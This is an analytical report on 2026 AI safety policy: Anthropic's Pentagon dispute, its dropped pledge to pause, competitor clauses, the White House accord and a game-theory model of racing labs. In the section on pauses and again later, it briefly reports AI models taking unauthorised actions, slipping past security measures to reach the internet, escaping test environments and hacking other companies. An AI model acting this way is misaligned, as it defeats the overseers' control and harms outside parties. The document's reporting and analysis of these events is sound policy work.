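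OpenAI's weapons clause barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so this protects less than a flat prohibition. After criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

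OpenAI, the replacement supplier, ended up with a surveillance limit that resembled Anthropic's, at least in wording. Anthropic's refusal may have helped cause this, because the public dispute made people look closely at OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's technical controls could also restrain the Pentagon more than a contract Anthropic had no means of enforcing. The work is classified, so outsiders can't easily check either company's limits.

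xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work shortly before the break, according to Axios. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, as saying in September that about 90% of classified use had moved. The work on Maven had moved months earlier, and he expected to finish by the end of the month.

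Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He is a party to the dispute and had a strong motive to say so. Another official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, although he blamed those systems' missing features more than their models. Michael also thought that depending on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. So Anthropic would probably have lost some of this work even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

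### What the refusal cost and gained

The Pentagon contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic says it had already given up more, several hundred million dollars, by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

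The blacklist threatened far more. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

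Anthropic produced these estimates for a lawsuit in which larger losses helped its case. In April, the court in Washington refused to suspend the designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast. That month the company reported an annual rate of more than $30 billion, although revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

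Some consumers rewarded the refusal. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American downloads of the Claude app rose by 37% on the day of the break and by another 51% the next day, when it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. People deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often that day as the day before. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 additional subscribers to replace $100 million a year in revenue, before the cost of serving them. An app at the top of the charts could plausibly gain that many, but downloads don't show how many people subscribed or stayed for a year.

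Anthropic's refusal may also have helped it recruit and keep staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over her company's deal. Skilled researchers are scarce, as Google had found in 2018, so a good reputation among them could be worth more than a contract. No public figures show how many people have joined Anthropic or stayed there because of the refusal.

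These losses leave a developer with fewer customers to cover its training costs, but they are not adverse selection. Suppose a developer spends 900 million a year on training its models and has ten large customers, each of whom pays 110 million and costs 10 million to serve. Its profit is 100 million. If one customer leaves for a rival, that profit falls to zero, and the rival has an extra 100 million to spend on its next model. But the other nine customers still cost 10 million each to serve, so the developer has no reason to think they will now leave one by one. A developer can survive many such departures if its other business is growing, as Anthropic's was. If it is barely covering its training costs, a single large customer may decide whether it can keep up.

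### Whether buyers pay for safety

Business customers have reasons to pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation, so the agencies will pay the developer for a safer model or train it further themselves.

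In this model, competition usually makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with fewer costly accidents takes business from the others. But the developer may invest too little. If extra safety training would save each of ten agencies 50,000 a year, it is worth 500,000 to them together, but a developer that can bargain for only half of that in higher fees will not spend 300,000 on the training. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem, since the agencies would be willing to pay more between them but each negotiates its fee separately.

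An agency's incentive to invest in safety depends on how much of the harm from accidents it bears. In a version of the model where doubling the safety training data halves the number of accidents, and leaving aside what the developer contributes, the agency's investment rises with the square root of the harm it bears. An agency that would pay for 10,000 training examples if it bore all the harm would pay for only 5,000 if three-quarters of the harm fell on other people, and accidents would be twice as common. If it bore none of the harm, it would pay for nothing. Fines can restore the incentive by charging the agency for harm to others.

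Tsoy's results are theoretical, use no data on real customers, and exclude catastrophic risks. The main model also has only one developer, so it can't show whether a less careful competitor would take that developer's business.

Anthropic's two exceptions differ in whom they protect. The limit on surveillance protects Americans who are neither the Pentagon's suppliers nor its users, and it makes the product less useful to the Pentagon. The limit on autonomous weapons also protects the Pentagon's own soldiers, since an unreliable weapon could kill them as well as civilians. The Pentagon therefore had its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but it wanted to judge for itself when a weapon was reliable enough.

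There is little evidence about what companies look for when they choose a model. In 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses that build products on language models and found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year. Most of the others had moved to a newer model from the same company or kept the one they had. Menlo found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business use, with 32% against 25%, but attributed much of this lead to Claude's skill at writing software. A reputation for safety evidently didn't stop Anthropic from leading the market. The low rate of switching suggests a fairly high loyalty value, which would protect a developer whose limits have little effect on its customers.

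Companies may still care about how their suppliers treat other people, since a scandal could hurt them too. But the roughly 100 businesses that contacted Anthropic in March were worried about the government's reaction to its refusal, and at least one of its partners moved work elsewhere.

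## Anthropic's pledge to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic lost one customer and put some related business at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. If it paused training new models for long, it could lose customers of every kind, because any of them might move to a rival with a better model. Yet from September 2023 Anthropic publicly promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because it feared that competitors would carry on while it paused. Since then it has held back training at least twice.

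The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how the company manages the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. It was the first such policy published by a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

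### The pledge and its exceptions

The first version set out if-then rules. It defined levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. The policy described the lower levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

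Even this version had an exception, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met that description.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" measures. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. This made every commitment in the policy conditional on what competitors did, but the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

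Anthropic introduced the safeguards that came due while the pledge was in force. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which includes better protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters that block dangerous requests about biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the security standard, so that safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the dangers ASL-3 addressed were more likely to come from users getting around the filters than from an employee stealing the weights.

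### Two lists

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge to pause. The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations in the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but there is no evidence that the two events were connected.

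Some of the old policy's requirements moved from the first list to the second. For example, strong protection against theft by other countries' governments became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 safeguards, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The first revision, in April, was mostly clarifications, including that Anthropic might pause even where the policy did not require it. Later revisions made more substantive changes, such as new thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, and new rules for sharing and reviewing Risk Reports.

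### Three clauses about competitors

A competitor clause is a term in a safety policy that makes a commitment depend on what rival developers do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced three, and they were unchanged in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July.

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the clause | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
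| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Reduce risk at least as much as they do, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

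"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Under version 3.4, this happens if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is progressing at twice its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a major reason. For example, if developers used to triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they made a ninefold annual gain. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

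The first two clauses apply when restraint would do Anthropic relatively little harm. A company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, and a company whose rivals are all careful is less likely to lose customers by being careful too. None of the clauses requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt it most. Similarly, giving up credit scores hurts an insurer most when its rivals still use them.

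The second clause is also hard to trigger because a single careless competitor is enough to prevent it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, there would be only a 41% chance that all four could.

When Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, its policy now favours carrying on. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic's safeguards stayed at the higher level unless it found that a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first two clauses of the current policy require a delay only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgment.

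The first clause may already be relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was not sure. Even if Anthropic is about to develop a "highly capable" model, the clause requires a delay only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. That would be hard to establish while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

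### A danger that had not yet arisen

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" and only looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept this wording in July. As with Root's promise to drop credit scores, no rival had taken Anthropic's customers because of the pledge.

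Competitors had still influenced the decision. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that, without regulation, no company could slow down alone.

Like the loss of the Pentagon contract, a pause would reduce Anthropic's sales and weaken its technical position without causing adverse selection. Anthropic also claims that the public would suffer if Anthropic fell behind, a claim an insurer would rarely make about itself.

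That claim is right only if Anthropic's competitors would keep going, Anthropic would fall far enough behind for its safety research to suffer, and that harm would outweigh the benefit of having one fewer company pushing AI forward. The last condition is the most doubtful. Amodei admits in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's new models spur its rivals to move faster, a pause might slow them down a little.

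A longer pause would also use up more of Anthropic's lead. If the company were three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week pause would use up half of that. If AI research were moving at twice its former speed, Anthropic would miss as much progress in those six weeks as it would once have missed in twelve. A pause would therefore set the company back especially far at the threshold for automated research, where the dangers may also grow fastest.

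The 2024 exception already covered careless rivals, so fear of them alone did not require Anthropic to drop the pledge. Williams and Freund think relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the total risk, even when it was adding a lot. The new policy still allows this argument, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

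### Impossible standards and unclear thresholds

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that do not depend on competition. The research organisation RAND had written that its highest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had made that standard a condition for training, it might have had to pause indefinitely.

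Arguably, a pledge to pause until safeguards are ready matters only when the safeguards are hard to build. But if no company can meet the standard, a pause by Anthropic alone would leave its competitors' models just as vulnerable to theft. A rule that made every developer wait would avoid this problem, but it would not make the standard achievable.

Thresholds had also proved less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing these tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that its own uncertainty weakened its case,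 and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. If the evidence is evenly balanced and declaring a crossing would trigger a costly pause, a company has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed.

Events in early 2026 suggest how this might happen. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. To its credit, Anthropic published a report on the danger of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 abolished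 the threshold two weeks later.

The November declaration fits the same explanation, since Anthropic announced that it had met the higher threshold after meeting it no longer triggered an automatic pause. But it made the announcement in a prospectus, and companies can be liable for leaving important facts out of one. Investors may also have seen fast research progress as good news.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

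### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action, while a report that admits a high risk and defends the release would draw less. They also thought an actual pause would have given governments a credible warning, and they worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

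They also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models. Such promises would cost Anthropic much less than a pause, so competitors would gain little if it kept them. They argued that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

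Their view became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the Risk Reports and the roadmap, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and some people now trust its promises less.

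Mowshowitz (2026) is more critical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety, and that even its own standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the second and third competitor clauses are of limited use, because Anthropic could match the most careful developer and still not be careful enough.

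### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also has a competitor clause. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

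This clause resembles Anthropic's 2024 exception, since OpenAI starts with stronger safeguards and can lower them if a rival has weaker ones. The clause's public conditions make it harder to abuse, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a lot if a rival were very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and the rival's rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival, and only its own judgment about overall risk would stop it.

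Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. In the 2025 versions, the company wrote that its safety measures would protect society effectively only if other developers provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. It did not specify what a competitor would have to do, or what evidence Google would need, before Google changed course.

All three companies have thus reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. Anthropic's second and third clauses also require it to do more if its rivals do more, which could help raise standards if other developers moved first.

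### Pausing without a promise

In late July 2026, Anthropic reported two incidents involving its models, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

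OpenAI disclosed a pause before Anthropic did. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical staff away from developing more capable models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

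Anthropic was also holding back general release of some new models until it had better filters against misuse, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected a six-week delay to drive away Anthropic's best customers.

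These pauses suggest that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without serious harm to its business. They are weak evidence about what would happen if it had to wait a year or more for a safeguard that did not yet exist. Anthropic also chose when its pauses would end, and at least one major competitor, OpenAI, was delayed too.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules. By November, Amodei wanted legislation to slow AI development. He discussed two approaches, limiting the computing power used for AI research and blocking new models until their developers had matching safeguards, and he preferred the second. Such a law would impose on every developer something close to the pledge Anthropic had dropped.

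### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has also made it easier for outsiders to check its work. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models in numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, so outside reviewers can dispute each claim separately. The report also lists the argument's limitations. In October Anthropic completed one of its roadmap goals almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

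Competition limits how much of this the public can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Credit card companies stopped reporting repayments out of a similar fear of helping rivals. Secrecy also makes competitor clauses harder to apply, because a developer needs evidence of how careful its rivals are.

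Evaluators working inside a company can see evidence that the public can't. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what the METR staff publish. By late November, according to Johnson, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also had evaluators inside the company.

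OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Amodei calls his theory of how one company's example spreads the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the reverse of cream-skimming, because the company with the constraint attracts the best people and its rivals adopt the constraint to compete for them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise a practice to look like a good fit, which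 could give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

Anthropic's example probably put pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI might have done much the same without it. OpenAI's announcement came a month after Anthropic's, and Amodei had publicly called for outside evaluators earlier in the autumn. A White House accord had also recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and models from both companies had broken out of test environments during the summer, which gave OpenAI its own reasons to bring in outsiders. Its agreements with four organisations may well have taken more than a month to negotiate.

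Embedded evaluators are also easier to copy than a long pause. They take up staff time and can embarrass the company, but the company can keep training and selling its models while they work. Amodei's theory is more convincing for practices like this than for those that would let a rival get ahead.

### Laws that hold developers to their policies

Anthropic credits voluntary policies, including its own, with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require large AI developers to have a safety framework but let them decide much of what it contains.

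Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A company can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a developer withdraw its promises openly but penalises it for breaking them secretly. Under a similar law for car insurers, Root could have kept using credit scores, but it would have had to announce and explain its change of mind.

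New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a common rule on pausing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and to restrict or withdraw it if necessary. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer under competitive pressure could make them lenient, although European regulators can challenge its assessment.

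Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore have little legal force. The Risk Reports have more support in law because, according to Williams and Freund, they broadly match the information that California and the EU code already call for.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about every 18 minutes. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $900 million.

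## The White House accord and models of mutual restraint

Anthropic's pledge to pause bound only Anthropic. On 29 September 2026, it joined five other companies (OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia) and President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord applies the same requests to all six companies, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

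### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks each company to have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. Each company should also hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the results and make sure any problems are fixed. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems they were not meant to enter. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

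The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties for violations and mentions that laws might follow. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

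The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which the White House published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

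The companies have little reason to break these promises. Going without an auditor would save money and might avoid embarrassing findings, but it wouldn't let a company offer customers a noticeably better model. Anthropic and OpenAI already worked with outside evaluators when they agreed to the deadlines. British insurers likewise had little to gain by leaving their genetics code, but their trade body also made compliance a condition of membership, whereas a company that ignores the accord risks mainly bad publicity and Trump's displeasure.

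### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The sixteen included Microsoft, Amazon and every company that signed the 2026 accord except xAI.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

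These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company that protects its weights well may not want to describe how, and would score zero if it said nothing. But the public had no better way to check, and a company has little reason to spend money keeping a promise that nobody can check. The accord's external auditors could help, although the accord does not require companies to publish their findings.

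Companies have been more willing to publish plans. Twelve published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### What the companies' own staff asked for

Two months before the accord, employees of the leading developers had asked for something more ambitious. Their statement of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies.

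More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The number of signatories later reached 1,386.

The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents a developer from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

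The accord could help outsiders judge whether a company's controls work, but it provides no way for companies to agree on a slower pace or to check that everyone is keeping to it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

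### A model of three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how much one developer could achieve by slowing down alone. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable, and keep that share fixed throughout the period. Each also devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

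A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what they all have at stake. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn how to make models safe, which reduces the danger from each later model.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. The wait itself costs it 0.25% of the value it expects, because money is worth less later, and its lower chance of winning the prize costs it another 2.5%. Its delay also removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three labs, since the other two carry on. The lab will therefore accept the delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the cumulative risk by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25 percentage points. (Cumulative risk here is the sum of the monthly risks, which can exceed 100%.)

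In general, that threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 1/2.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so none falls behind the others. A month's delay is then worth it for them if it cuts the cumulative risk by just 0.25 points. The table shows the results for Gan's main scenario.

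| Who slows down | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each lab | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at each lab | 6% |

At first, 0.06% of computing power is close to a complete halt. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the time labs under the common rule finish, 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing lab started with. Labs under the common rule take 69 months to finish, compared with 18 months for racing labs.

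When one lab restrains itself, most of the drop in risk comes from that lab's own restraint. If the other two stayed at 50%, the risk under Gan's formula would still fall to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. Their slowdown to 35% lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points. But the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

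A voluntary pledge by all three labs would also fail in this model, because each lab would do better by speeding up again while the others held back. Only a rule that binds all three can keep them at the slower pace.

The accord doesn't limit research, so in the model the labs race as before. Its audits might still help by making labs do more safety work. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to about 54%, slightly lower than if one lab almost stopped. The labs would offset part of this benefit by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, since faster progress would be less dangerous. The accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, so this gain might not happen.

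Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, which is for every lab to publish its findings about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would choose the coordinated pace. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan describes his inputs as a scenario, not as estimates. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe, the 18 months and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the contest sensitivity to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. The next table shows how the race changes when only one assumption changes.

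| Assumption | Capability research at each racing lab | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 50% | 75% |
| Two labs instead of three | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much | 8% | 49% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 95% | 81% |
| Prize is a quarter of what is at stake, not half | 8% | 49% |

These results still leave much more risk than the 6% under a common rule. But coordination has a smaller benefit if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race to 25%, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the chance in a full-speed race is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the race he assumes, because the labs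 would want to go faster even without a prize.

The result also holds only if delay makes AI safer. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so no lab in a race would choose to do it, nor would a common rule require it.

Rivals may even respond to one lab's slowdown by speeding up. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario is exactly at this threshold, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown, but they do slow down in response to a large one.

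Customers matter very little in the model. A lab that does less research has more computing power to serve them but earns no extra revenue from doing so. In reality, that revenue could make restraint cheaper, unless customers left for a rival's better AI. The model therefore covers the loss of competitive position but not adverse selection.

The common rule is also the best one for the labs, because it maximises their joint profits. Consumers might prefer a faster pace, to get better AI sooner, or a slower one, because a catastrophe would hurt many people besides the labs' owners. An agreement among competitors can also reduce competition. Gan mentions that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and some critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

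### When rivals can respond

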